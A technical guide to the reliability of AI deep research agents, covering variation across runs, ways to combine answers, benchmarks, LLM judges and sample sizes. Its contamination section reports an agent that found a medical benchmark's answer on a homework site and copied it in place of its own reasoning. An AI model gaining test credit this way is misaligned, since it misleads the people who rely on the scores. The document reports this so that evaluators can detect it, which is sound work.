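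Few studies have measured full deep research reports. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's agent one cybersecurity prompt ten times on the same day. A typical report had about 5,300 words, named 162 distinct entities (such as companies, products and hacker groups) and cited 79 URLs. The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for URLs. At those sizes, two reports would share about 35 entities and one or two URLs. One prompt isn't enough to show how the product normally behaves, and a language model extracted the entities, which people did not fully check.

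The low URL overlap also overstates how much the evidence differed. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) ran 80 queries 20 times each and found that repeated runs often retrieve different pages from the same sites. When *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared cited domains instead of URLs, the overlap was about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) also measured how much final answers varied. They ran an agent built on an open Qwen model ten times on each of 20 hard questions. Two runs on the same question gave different answers 62% of the time. Only 24% of the answers were correct, so much of the disagreement was between wrong answers.

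Runs of the same model can reach different conclusions from identical evidence. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three runs of the same model received the same simulated financial data and had to decide whether returns were predictable. For three recent models, all three runs agreed on 70–85% of the datasets.

### Why instances disagree

A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. To find out where randomness matters most, Zhai and colleagues raised the temperature for one part of the agent at one step and kept the rest as predictable as possible. The search tool was designed to return the same results for the same query.

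| Step with added randomness | How often two runs gave different answers |
|---|---|
| First | 53% |
| Second | 38% |
| Third | 34% |

These figures are averages over two temperatures and three parts of the agent. An early difference has more effect because every later step builds on it. Randomness in how the agent reasoned about the first results led to more disagreement (61%) than randomness in writing the first query (44%). With 20 questions, small gaps between these figures mean little.

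A developer who uses a model through a company's API can't remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, because the output can also depend on which other requests the servers process at the same time.

Search results change too. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that Google returned noticeably different results when the same query was sent twice almost at once, and that the differences were larger a week later. Over longer periods, products change which pages of a website they cite. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that 63–67% of the differences in how often they cited a site's pages were repeatable within a two-week window. Between windows ten weeks apart, 14% of the differences were shared for ChatGPT, 29% for Gemini and 0% for Perplexity.

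Finally, an instance may run out of time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes tests that stopped any run still going after 120 seconds and counted it as wrong. One slow page can therefore give two otherwise similar runs different results. When combining answers, a builder should record a timeout as a missing vote.

### Why instances agree on an error

Five instances of one model have the same parametric knowledge and tend to interpret pages the same way. If they also use the same search index, a misleading page that ranks first can reach all of them. Their agreement then adds little evidence, just as ten copies of a press release count as one source.

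Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a case where repeating a question to one product would hide a disagreement between products. When they asked for three folk sports from Karnataka, a state in India, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 responses. Perplexity never mentioned Kambala and listed the same three sports in all 100 of its responses. Both lists may be valid, but someone who asked only Perplexity would see perfect agreement and no sign that another product would answer differently.

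Using different models does not guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models will give the same answer more often when choosing from a few options than when answering an open question.

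*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem when language models judge other models' answers. Judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same provider. Of the combinations tested, mixing leading commercial models with open ones gave the most independent information.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose n instances, with n odd, are each right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that more than half are right is

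M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

If five instances each answer correctly with probability p = 0.6, independently of one another, the probabilities of exactly three, four and five correct answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078. A majority vote is therefore correct 68% of the time. At p = 0.4 it is correct 32% of the time, so voting makes a weak agent worse.

This counts only strict majorities, where the right answer gets at least three of the five votes. In an open-ended search, wrong answers often differ from one another. If they all differ, two matching correct answers are enough to win a plurality (more votes than any other answer).

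Shared errors reduce the gain. If all five instances share one outcome half the time and are independent otherwise, the majority is right

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 68% = 64%

of the time. Adding instances can't raise this above 80%, because the shared half stays at 60%.

| Five instances | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strict majority, independent | 68% | 32% |
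| Strict majority, one shared outcome half the time | 64% | 36% |
| Plurality, independent, every wrong answer different | 91% | 66% |
| At least one right, independent | 99% | 92% |

Average accuracy can also hide a split between easy and misleading questions. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a hidden "shared failure" that changes every voter's error rate at once. For example, suppose instances are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, where a misleading page ranks first. The average is still 60%, but a majority vote of five instances is right 99% of the time on the easy half and 16% on the misleading half, or only 58% overall.

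Real search agents show both effects. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) ran five models eight times per question on four test sets and took the most common answer. On BrowseComp, this raised the accuracy of the open model Kimi-K2.5 from 35.0% to 52.8%. Requiring a strict majority could not have raised accuracy if the runs had been independent, each with a 35% chance of answering any question correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, the same model's accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 80.7%. If those runs had been independent, each with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, a strict majority would have been right 94% of the time.

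The 99% chance that at least one of five instances is right is useful only if something can identify the right answer. For Kimi-K2.5 on BrowseComp, at least one of the eight runs was right on 73.6% of the questions, about 21 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the vote.

### Ways to combine short answers

The 2025 paper that introduced BrowseComp, by Wei, Sun and colleagues, used the model's own stated confidence to combine repeated attempts. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) report gains from confidence that are consistent with that work. They compared several methods of combining eight runs per question, using the same model for the searching and, where needed, the combining. The table shows scores for two open models, GLM-4.7-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5, on 150 BrowseComp questions and on ResearchRubrics, a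 set of 101 long-report tasks.

| Method | BrowseComp, GLM | BrowseComp, MiniMax | Reports, GLM | Reports, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 27.4 | 50.2 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Most common answer | 32.7 | 60.7 | – | – |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 50.7 | 66.7 | – | – |
| The most confident run | 51.3 | 70.7 | 37.7 | 39.0 |
| Merge the final answers | 53.3 | 70.7 | 36.8 | 44.0 |
| Merge summaries of the runs | 55.3 | 70.0 | 31.7 | 40.3 |
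| Merge by searching the traces | 56.0 | 71.3 | 45.3 | 45.4 |

Majority voting needs almost no extra computation once the runs exist, but it ignores how each answer was found. GLM gained five points from majority voting and 23 from weighting the votes by confidence, so the correct answer must often have been in the minority. The last four methods have similar scores for MiniMax on BrowseComp, where one question is worth 0.7 points.

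Confidence helps only when it tracks accuracy. It did on BrowseComp, but Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation between stated confidence and quality on the two test sets with long responses. Kook and colleagues tested another kind of confidence, calculated from the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. Search agents copy many words from the pages in their context, and copied words get a high probability whether or not the page is relevant. On questions where every run was wrong, the average confidence was still 87% of its peak.

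The proposed alternative to the probability-based vote weights each run by the largest share of its answer's words found in any one page it retrieved. It beat the probability-based vote in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test set and tied in the other two. The gain was largest on 122 BrowseComp-Plus questions where only one or two of eight runs were right. The new vote chose correctly on 84.4% of these, compared with 49.2% for the probability-based vote. In 24 of the 26 cases where the new vote missed a correct answer that one of the runs had given, the winning run had found pages on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion. A manipulated page that agents copy from would also raise the weight of a false answer.

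A judge can instead select one finished run. In *TRACE*, Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026) trained a small model to score runs by their queries and evidence, including which documents several runs had opened. With 16 runs per question, it averaged 78.6% accuracy on three test sets, compared with 75.5% for majority voting and 59.7% for a single run. Without the links between runs, its accuracy fell to 72.7%, below that of majority voting. On a separate set of simpler questions, selecting from eight runs was almost as accurate as voting over 64 (43.3% against 43.6%).

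Merging can combine facts that no single run found together, but it can also introduce errors. When Zhou and colleagues tried the trace-searching method from the table with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, as the merger, the method averaged 68.9%, lower than a plain vote. On one test set, runs by gpt-oss-120b were right 84.9% of the time on average, but the merged answers were right only 76.6% of the time. Lee and colleagues got better results when the merging model was stronger than the searching model. A builder should therefore use a merger at least as capable as the searchers and compare it with a plain vote.

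When Lee and colleagues merged eight runs by searching their traces, merging added 5.7% to the cost of the runs, because the merger read only selected parts of the traces. Summarizing every run before merging added 41%.

### Long reports

Two long reports are almost never identical, so a majority vote can't choose between whole reports. Picking the most confident report barely improved the results in the table above, and summarizing GLM's reports before merging them made the result worse than a single run. Lee and colleagues' merging agent did much worse when it had to choose one report instead of writing a new one. They suggest that each report is good in different places.

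A builder can compare reports claim by claim. Zhai and colleagues split each report into small factual statements and had a language model group the ones with the same meaning. A builder could use the same grouping to record which reports state each claim, which contradict it and which don't mention it.

A report that omits a claim should not count as evidence against it. If one of five reports mentions a lawsuit, the other instances may not have found it. In Pykälä and Kaski's test, the number of different entities was still growing at the tenth report, so keeping only what most reports mention would discard a great deal. Keeping everything, however, would include each report's errors. It is better to check a claim that appears in only one report against the page it cites, and to count claims as disagreeing only when they can't both be true.

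The merged report also needs new citation checks. In Pykälä and Kaski's data, two typical reports shared only four of 678 pairs of an entity and its cited URL. Merging could therefore easily attach a link from one report to a claim from another.

Zhai and colleagues also tried to make the runs themselves more alike. They required structured notes and reasoning, and in the early steps they had the agent draft several sets of queries and keep only the queries common to all of them. Disagreement on final answers fell from 62% to 38%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. Their measure of average variation across answers, findings and citations fell from 0.69 to 0.47. They call this a 22% reduction, but the drop is 0.22, or about a third. Two runs that send the same queries will also miss the same pages, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

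### Many different questions at once

Instances can also work on different questions in parallel. If 200 questions take ten minutes each, one instance takes about 33 hours to answer them all, and 20 instances take 100 minutes if rate limits allow. Each question still gets a single attempt, so this raises throughput without making any answer more reliable.

The answers may also contradict each other. One instance might correctly report that 22 EU states have ratified the Istanbul Convention. Another, asked which states have not, might find an outdated list of six that includes Latvia. Each answer looks reasonable alone, but together they imply that the EU has 28 members, when it has 27.

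Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, built 390 sets of related questions to measure contradictions between a model's answers. Their method extracts the claims each answer commits the model to, uses a logic solver to check whether all the claims can be true together, and revises answers when they can't. A score for consistency across each set rose from 0.56 to 0.94, while the accuracy of individual answers stayed about the same. The questions tested reasoning over given information, so web research could give different results.

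For a batch of web questions, a builder can have every instance return its main facts in a fixed form: subject, relation, value, date and source. A program can then compare facts about the same subject and check totals. When two facts conflict, an agent should reopen both sources instead of changing whichever answer is easier to revise. Giving all instances the same definitions and cutoff date prevents some conflicts.

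### When to run another instance

If each instance is right 60% of the time and the runs are independent, a majority vote is right 65% of the time with three instances and 68% with five. The agent that Lin and colleagues tested with three calls per step cost about $0.66 per question. At that price, the first two extra runs cost about $27 for each additional correct answer, and the next two cost about $38. If the instances share one outcome half the time, the gain is halved and the $38 becomes $76. Another pair of runs is worth adding only if an additional correct answer is worth more than it costs.

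Running extra instances only when needed uses less compute on average. *BrowseConf* (2025) describes an agent that tries again only when its confidence is low. The agent averaged between 2.06 and 5.72 runs per question, depending on the model and version, and its accuracy was competitive with methods that always used ten.

A builder could use disagreement in a similar way:

1. Run two instances within a short time, and save their search results. Repeat a run that timed out or failed.

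2. Compare the answers after converting names, dates and units to the same form. For a report or list, compare the claims the conclusion depends on.

3. If the answers agree, compare their sources. When both rest on one page or one origin, check the original record or run a different model with a different search engine. A third identical instance would probably find the same page.

4. If they disagree, look for the earliest difference in the traces that could explain it. The instances may have read the question differently or used pages from different years. Opening one decisive page can settle this for less than the cost of a full run.

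5. If the conflict remains, add instances one at a time. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) describes a rule that stops when the estimated confidence in the leading answer passes 95%. If the estimate starts with no preference between the leader and its rival, this takes four votes to none or six to one. The 95% refers to which answer the instances favor, which may still be wrong.

6. Set a maximum, such as seven runs, and accept that some questions will have no clear winner. In Busch-Geertsema and colleagues' data, eight runs almost always identified the most frequent first item when it led by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, they did so only about half the time, and 25 runs only 60% of the time. In such a case, the agent should present the competing answers with their evidence or abstain.

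For a question where a mistake would be serious, the agent should check the decisive source even if every instance agrees.

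## Measuring whether the system is reliable

A builder who adds subagents, extra instances or a citation check needs to know whether the change improved the answers. A test can mislead if it credits an agent for work the agent didn't do, relies on a biased judge, or has too few questions to tell an improvement from luck.

### What different tests can detect

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
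|---|---|---|
| Short answers on the live web (BrowseComp) | Whether the agent finds a hard fact with a real search engine | Whether the answer came from memory, whether citations support it, whether a longer answer would be complete |
| Short answers from a fixed collection (BrowseComp-Plus) | Whether the queries found the known evidence and the agent used it | Dead links, blocked pages, changing search results |
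| Reports from the live web (LiveResearchBench) | Gaps, contradictions and poor citations in the kind of work users ask for | Errors that the judge doesn't notice |

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 report tasks that took over 1,500 hours of human work to build. The researchers surveyed users about what they would ask, and experts wrote the questions. The experts then used clarifying questions from two deep research models to define the scope, audience and format. Many tasks ask for information up to the current date, so the right answer changes over time. Each task has its own checklist. For a question about the US market for enterprise AI services, one item is whether the report gives the market's size for both 2024 and 2025.

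Two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored reports from 17 systems, five of which are shown in the table. Coverage is the share of checklist items a report met. The citation score starts at 100 and falls with each claim that lacks a suitable citation.

| System | Presentation | Consistency | Coverage | Citation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Deep Research, with GPT-5 | 81.0 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 77.2 | 73.7 |
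| GPT-5 with search | 71.6 | 68.3 | 83.4 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Deerflow+, with GPT-5 | 78.8 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| Grok-4 Heavy | 75.9 | 59.4 | 89.3 | 64.7 | 72.3 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 71.3 | 64.2 | 85.0 | 30.9 | 62.9 |

In the full table, the four multi-agent systems average 71.3 and the eight single agents with web search average 65.3. (The paper's text gives 69.5 and 62.8.) Wang, Ming and colleagues conclude that dividing the work brings reliable gains, but the lead may come from stronger models, because two of the four systems ran on GPT-5 and GPT-5 alone scored about the same as they did. The averages also don't show a difference that users would notice. GPT-5 alone covered far more of what the questions asked for, while the two systems that ran on it cited more of their claims.

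The citation score depends on the number of uncited claims, not their share. A report with 18 or more uncited claims gets 10 points, however long it is. OpenAI's o3 agent wrote some of the longest reports, which may explain part of its low score.

*DEER* (Han, Kim et al., 2025) has 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields, which experts adapted from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions. A judge scores every report on the same 101 rubric items. For each task, the judge also gets an expert's notes on what a good report should contain, because it might otherwise miss errors that only a specialist would see. A separate module checks claims against their sources, including claims that rely on a citation in an earlier sentence.

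GPT-5 with search had the highest average score of 16 configurations, at 6.67. Without search it still averaged 5.88, because five of the seven dimensions cover qualities such as structure, style and analysis. Search raised the score for the integrity of the evidence from 2.11 to 5.63 but did not change the score for fulfilling the request, which was 5.57. A builder who looked only at the average could therefore miss a serious failure in search.

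### Near the ceiling on BrowseComp

The newest models answer about nine in ten BrowseComp questions. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, *BrowseComp* from the tracking site LLM Reference, and the website jc-aiwiki, which reproduces results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

| System | Score | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3% | jc-aiwiki |
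| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | LLM Reference |
| LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% | LLM Reference |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0% | jc-aiwiki |

These scores don't establish a ranking. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 differ by 0.7 points, but with 1,266 questions, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 2.2 points if the results are independent. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which favors models tested at more settings.

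The setup can affect the score more than the model does. Using several agents added 5.3 points in Anthropic's test. LongCat-2.5 could search for up to 1,024 rounds, while Kimi K3.1 Pro had a limit of 500 steps. OpenRouter ran four models with four search providers and several search limits. Its best result, in August 2026, was 89.0% (95% range 86.2–91.3%) for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine and 25 turns.

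A model that scores 91.5% still gets about 108 questions wrong. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an agent can complete a list, recognize that a question has no answer or cite pages that support its claims. The questions also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models have had more chance to learn the facts in training.

### Credit for what the model already knows

A run without search shows how much of a score could come from knowledge the model gained in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question with all tools removed. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%.

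With tools, again counting a question as solved if any of four attempts was right, MiniMax reached 73.0% and DeepSeek 69.8%. MiniMax looks slightly better, but it had less left to find. If C is the share solved without tools and S the share solved with them, then

share of the remaining questions solved by searching ≥ (S − C) / (1 − C)

The share is at least 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek. It could be higher, because a model may search and get wrong some questions it could answer from memory. A builder who keeps the result for each question can calculate the exact share.

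*LiveBrowseComp* also removed every document with evidence for the answer from BrowseComp-Plus and had agents search the rest. Six models averaged 6.2%, well below their 26.1% without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a failure because a good agent should keep a plausible answer when a search finds nothing. However, the scores count only correct answers, so an agent that abstains for lack of evidence also scores lower.

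To limit how much models could rely on memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. They dropped questions that any of three testers could solve within 30 minutes. Without search, no model got more than 2% right. With search, 11 models scored 28–43%, compared with 51–77% on BrowseComp. The results table shows drops of 14 to 36 points, although the abstract gives 25–40.

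People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, so the new ones don't seem harder for a person. The models' order also changed, with GLM 5.1 beating DeepSeek v3.2 by almost 17 points on BrowseComp but losing to it by almost four on the new questions. A builder comparing search skill therefore needs recent questions, and has to replace them as new models learn the facts.

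### Credit for finding the test

An agent with web access can also find the test's answers online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on six medical benchmarks. In one run, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch found the answer to its question on the homework site Chegg, dropped its own reasoning and copied the answer.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of leak. A search may return a URL that points to a benchmark or question bank, a page that contains the question's wording, or a page that contains both the question and its answer. The researchers detected these leaks with URL patterns, text matching and an LLM judge. On one benchmark that people checked in full, the judge found 83.3% of the exposed answers and raised no false alarms.

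By their counts, Tongyi DeepResearch saw an exposed answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older and widely copied test, but for only 1–8% in the other five. The effect on a score is

inflation = share of questions exposed × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

On MedMCQA, the agent answered about 97% of questions correctly when it saw the answer and 84% when it saw only a suspicious web address. If the questions with leaked answers were otherwise as hard as the others, the leaks raised its overall accuracy by about three percentage points.

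Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This matches the gap between the agent's overall score (24.8%) and its score on questions with no suspicious address (20.8%). But only three of the 149 questions had an exposed answer, and those three could have added at most about two points. A suspicious address may be an ordinary GitHub page, so the 4% probably includes differences in question difficulty.

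The rate of leaks also depends on the agent. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi DeepResearch encountered exposed answers for about 3% of the benchmark's questions.

Blocking the sites that host a benchmark helps, but misses copies on forums and study sites. A builder should also search the saved pages for the question's wording, and report the score with and without the affected questions. Private questions are safer, as long as nobody posts them online.

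### Why reruns differ

The live web keeps changing, so the same agent can score differently a month later. In tests such as LiveResearchBench, the date in the question also changes.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) shows how much an agent's results can change when it is rerun. The benchmark contains 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions, and an agent does well if it gathers relevant evidence and admits what is unknown. Jeong selected 657 questions that three open models had all failed, then ran the models again with less randomness. One of them, GLM-5.1, passed 26.6% of these questions. Another run at the same setting reversed 46.5% of the results near the boundary between passing and failing.

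Some of the improvement on a rerun comes from how the questions were selected. If every model failed a set of questions once, some of those failures were bad luck, and a model will often pass those questions the next time. A builder who collects an agent's failures, changes the agent and reruns only those questions will see an improvement even if the change did nothing. The builder also needs to rerun the old version on the same questions, to see how much it improves without the change.

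Jeong released a fixed list of 423 questions and saved tool responses. Saved responses let a builder replay an old run, but a new agent will send queries they don't cover. To compare two versions fairly on the live web, the builder should run both on each question at nearly the same time and alternate which goes first.

### When judges agree

An LLM judge is least reliable when it has to give a whole report one grade. Wang, Ming and colleagues tried ratings from 0 to 10 and got less than 60% agreement with people. Once a judge's overall assessment of a report was favorable, it rarely checked individual sentences for errors.

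Jeong gave judges a checklist instead. For each question, a strong model writes five to eight criteria, which then stay fixed for every answer and every judge. On whether drugs that target the brain's waste-clearance system could slow Alzheimer's disease, an answer must mention a certain protein, acknowledge that no such drug has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid calling any of them proven. Each criterion has a weight w from 1 to 3 and a verdict v of 1 (met), 0.5 (partly met) or 0:

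score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

If the three criteria had weights of 2, 3 and 3, an answer that fully met the first and third and got half credit for partly meeting the second would score (2 + 1.5 + 3) / 8 = 0.81.

The fixed checklist raised the rank correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. This shows the judges apply the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria are right, since all judges will miss whatever the checklist leaves out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven sets of graded ratings.

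OpenBioRQ's checklist scores also say little about search. GPT-5.5 passed 66.7% of the 657 questions with tools and 60.8% without them.

Its citation check found that only 0.7% of the 4,863 papers and trials cited by three open models did not exist. Of the real ones, 15.9% did not support the claim they were cited for, as judged by GLM-5.1. One answer gave roughly the right figure for a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy but cited a study about eyes.

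Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same citations and put the rate at 10.6%. People without medical training flagged even fewer and agreed only weakly with the judges. No medical experts have checked the sample, so the true rate is uncertain. The rate also depends on what counts as support, because GLM-5.1 rated another 46.7% of the citations as only partly supporting the claim.

Jeong also had a language model write a reference answer for each question. About 74% of the citations in these answers did not support the claims they were attached to, so model-written answers need to be checked before a builder uses them as an answer key.

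### Strict and lenient judges

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on citations directly. The team is from PricewaterhouseCoopers and overlaps with the one behind *Cited but Not Verified*. They took one long report on 25 topics, inserted errors into about 60% of its claims, and had eight models judge all 624 claim-citation pairs. One inserted error changed the Taylor series to a finite sum, although the cited calculus textbook defines it as infinite. Six LLM judges and a human reviewer had set the correct labels.

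The usual summary score, F1, hides an important difference between judges. The last column of this table follows from the paper's other figures.

| Judge | F1 for factual support | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 18% | 14% |

Suppose 77% of a report's citations support their claims. With these error rates, GPT-OSS-120B would pass 41% of the citations and GPT-5.4-mini would pass 66%. A builder who switched from the first judge to the second between two tests could mistake the difference for a large improvement in the agent.

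All eight judges were too strict about whether a page was relevant, and five were too strict about factual support. Strict judging may explain part of the low support rates in *Cited but Not Verified*. But the judges were tested on a single report full of planted errors, and their error rates may differ on ordinary reports. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the cost per decision varied by a factor of 49 while the differences in F1 for factual support were too small to rank the judges.

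Judges also react to things that have nothing to do with the answer's quality:

- In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a remark that an agent had done badly on a deep search task overturned 53% of the correct verdicts it contradicted. A remark that the agent had done well overturned 14%.
- All ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) gave higher scores to text labeled as their own than to text labeled as another's.
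- Four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) favored answers with more diverse citations, and did so more strongly than people, although they couldn't open the cited pages.

A builder should therefore remove system names and earlier verdicts from what the judge sees, and give it the text of the cited pages.

### Checking the judge against people

Some ways of validating a judge make it look better than it is. For LiveResearchBench's presentation checklist, a person first answered 300 items, then read the judges' reasoning and chose the judge whose assessment they preferred. The person chose Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 in 98.3% of cases. But each item has only two possible verdicts, so when these two judges disagreed, as they did on about 16% of items, one of them was bound to match the person. For missing citations, people checked 128 problems that the judges had flagged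 and confirmed 85.9% of them, which doesn't show how many problems the judges had missed.

A better method is to take a random sample of the citations the judge passed and another of those it rejected. Two people label each citation without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels, and a third settles disagreements. If the first two often disagree, the definition of support needs work before anyone concludes that the judge is inaccurate.

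Simple agreement can mislead. If 90% of citations are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1.

The two samples also allow a correction. Suppose the judge passes 60% of all citations, and people confirm 95 of 100 passes but overturn 30 of 100 rejections. The estimated share of good citations is then

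0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 69%

with a margin of error of about 4 points. The builder should do this separately for each system, since a judge may be stricter with one system's style of writing.

### How many questions are enough

If an agent answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 67% on 100 questions, this is 9.2 points, so the agent's accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 76%.

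Detecting a small improvement takes many more questions. For two systems with true accuracies p₁ and p₂ that differ by d, each answering its own set of questions, the number needed per system is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lin and colleagues got scores of 66% with one call per step and 68% with three, and detecting that difference requires an n of about 8,700.

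Pairing reduces this number. If both systems answer the same questions, the ones that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let s be the share of questions that exactly one system gets right. Then

n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

Detecting a two-point difference takes about 3,900 questions when s = 20% and about 1,950 when s = 10%. With 200 paired questions and s = 20%, a builder can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more.

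These formulas treat every result as independent, which claims from one report are not. A bad page or a careless subagent can spoil many claims at once. If each report has m claims and the correlation between their results is r, then

effective number of claims = total number of claims / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 50 reports of 40 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 claims carry about as much information as 408 independent ones.

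Repeated runs on the same question are not fully independent. If the correlation between them is 0.5, three runs on each of 200 questions give about as much information as 300 independent results, not 600. At 67% accuracy, the margin of error is 5.3 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for one run per question. Adding new questions would reduce the margin more than adding runs, but the extra runs show how stable the agent is.

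A builder can handle both problems by resampling whole questions. A program draws 200 questions at random from the 200 in the test, allowing duplicates, and keeps all of each question's runs and claims. It calculates the score, then repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times. The builder reports the range covered by the middle 95% of the scores.

### A plan for 200 questions

This plan compares an old version of an agent with a new one. The mix of questions is a starting point, and a builder should adjust it to match what users ask.

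| Questions | Type | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Short answers, at least half about facts from the last 90 days | Correct, wrong or abstained |
| 40 | Lists and tables | Fully correct, and F1 |
| 30 | Questions with no answer or a false premise | Abstained or corrected the premise |
| 50 | Reports | Checklist score and citation support |

1. Prepare the questions. Take them from real requests where possible, and have a second person confirm each answer and its sources. Write the checklists before seeing any answers. Keep these questions away from anyone who is tuning the agent.

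2. Choose one main comparison in advance, such as the share of short answers that are correct. With many scores and no main one, some will improve by chance. Decide also how much worse the other scores may get before the new version is unacceptable.

3. Run each version three times on every question, with both versions working on a question at nearly the same time. This makes 1,200 runs. At the $0.66 per question of Lin and colleagues' three-call agent, they would cost about $790. Then run both versions three times without search on the questions with short answers.

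4. Log everything needed to explain a result:
   - the model version, instructions, settings, search provider and limits
   - every query, with the time and the full list of results
   - the text of every page as the agent received it
   - errors, timeouts and rejected requests
   - each subagent's instructions and report
   - the final answer, tokens, cost and time

5. Score the answers. Keep wrong answers, abstentions and technical failures apart, and count a finished answer as correct only after checking it. In the reports, judge every cited claim against the saved page, and also count the claims that need a citation but have none. Checking claims that cite the same page together saves money. In Han and colleagues' tests, groups of 20 cut the cost by 72% and raised F1 from 87 to 92.

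6. Check the judge. For each version, have people label 100 citations that it passed and 100 that it rejected, spread across as many reports as possible, and correct the support rate as described above. Also have people grade a sample of the short answers and checklist items.

7. Look for false credit. Flag every run in which a saved page contains the question's wording or comes from a site that hosts the test. Recalculate the scores without those questions, and separately for the questions that the model could not answer without search.

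8. Report the difference between the versions with its 95% range, then the results for each type of question. The ranges for single types will be wide, since 80 questions with one run each give a margin of about 10 points. Include the share of questions that each version got right in all three runs. An agent that always answers the same two-thirds of the questions correctly and one that has a two-thirds chance on every question both average 67%, but the first gets 67% right all three times and the second only 30%. Add the median and slowest times, the cost per correct answer, the judge's error rates and the number of runs that failed.
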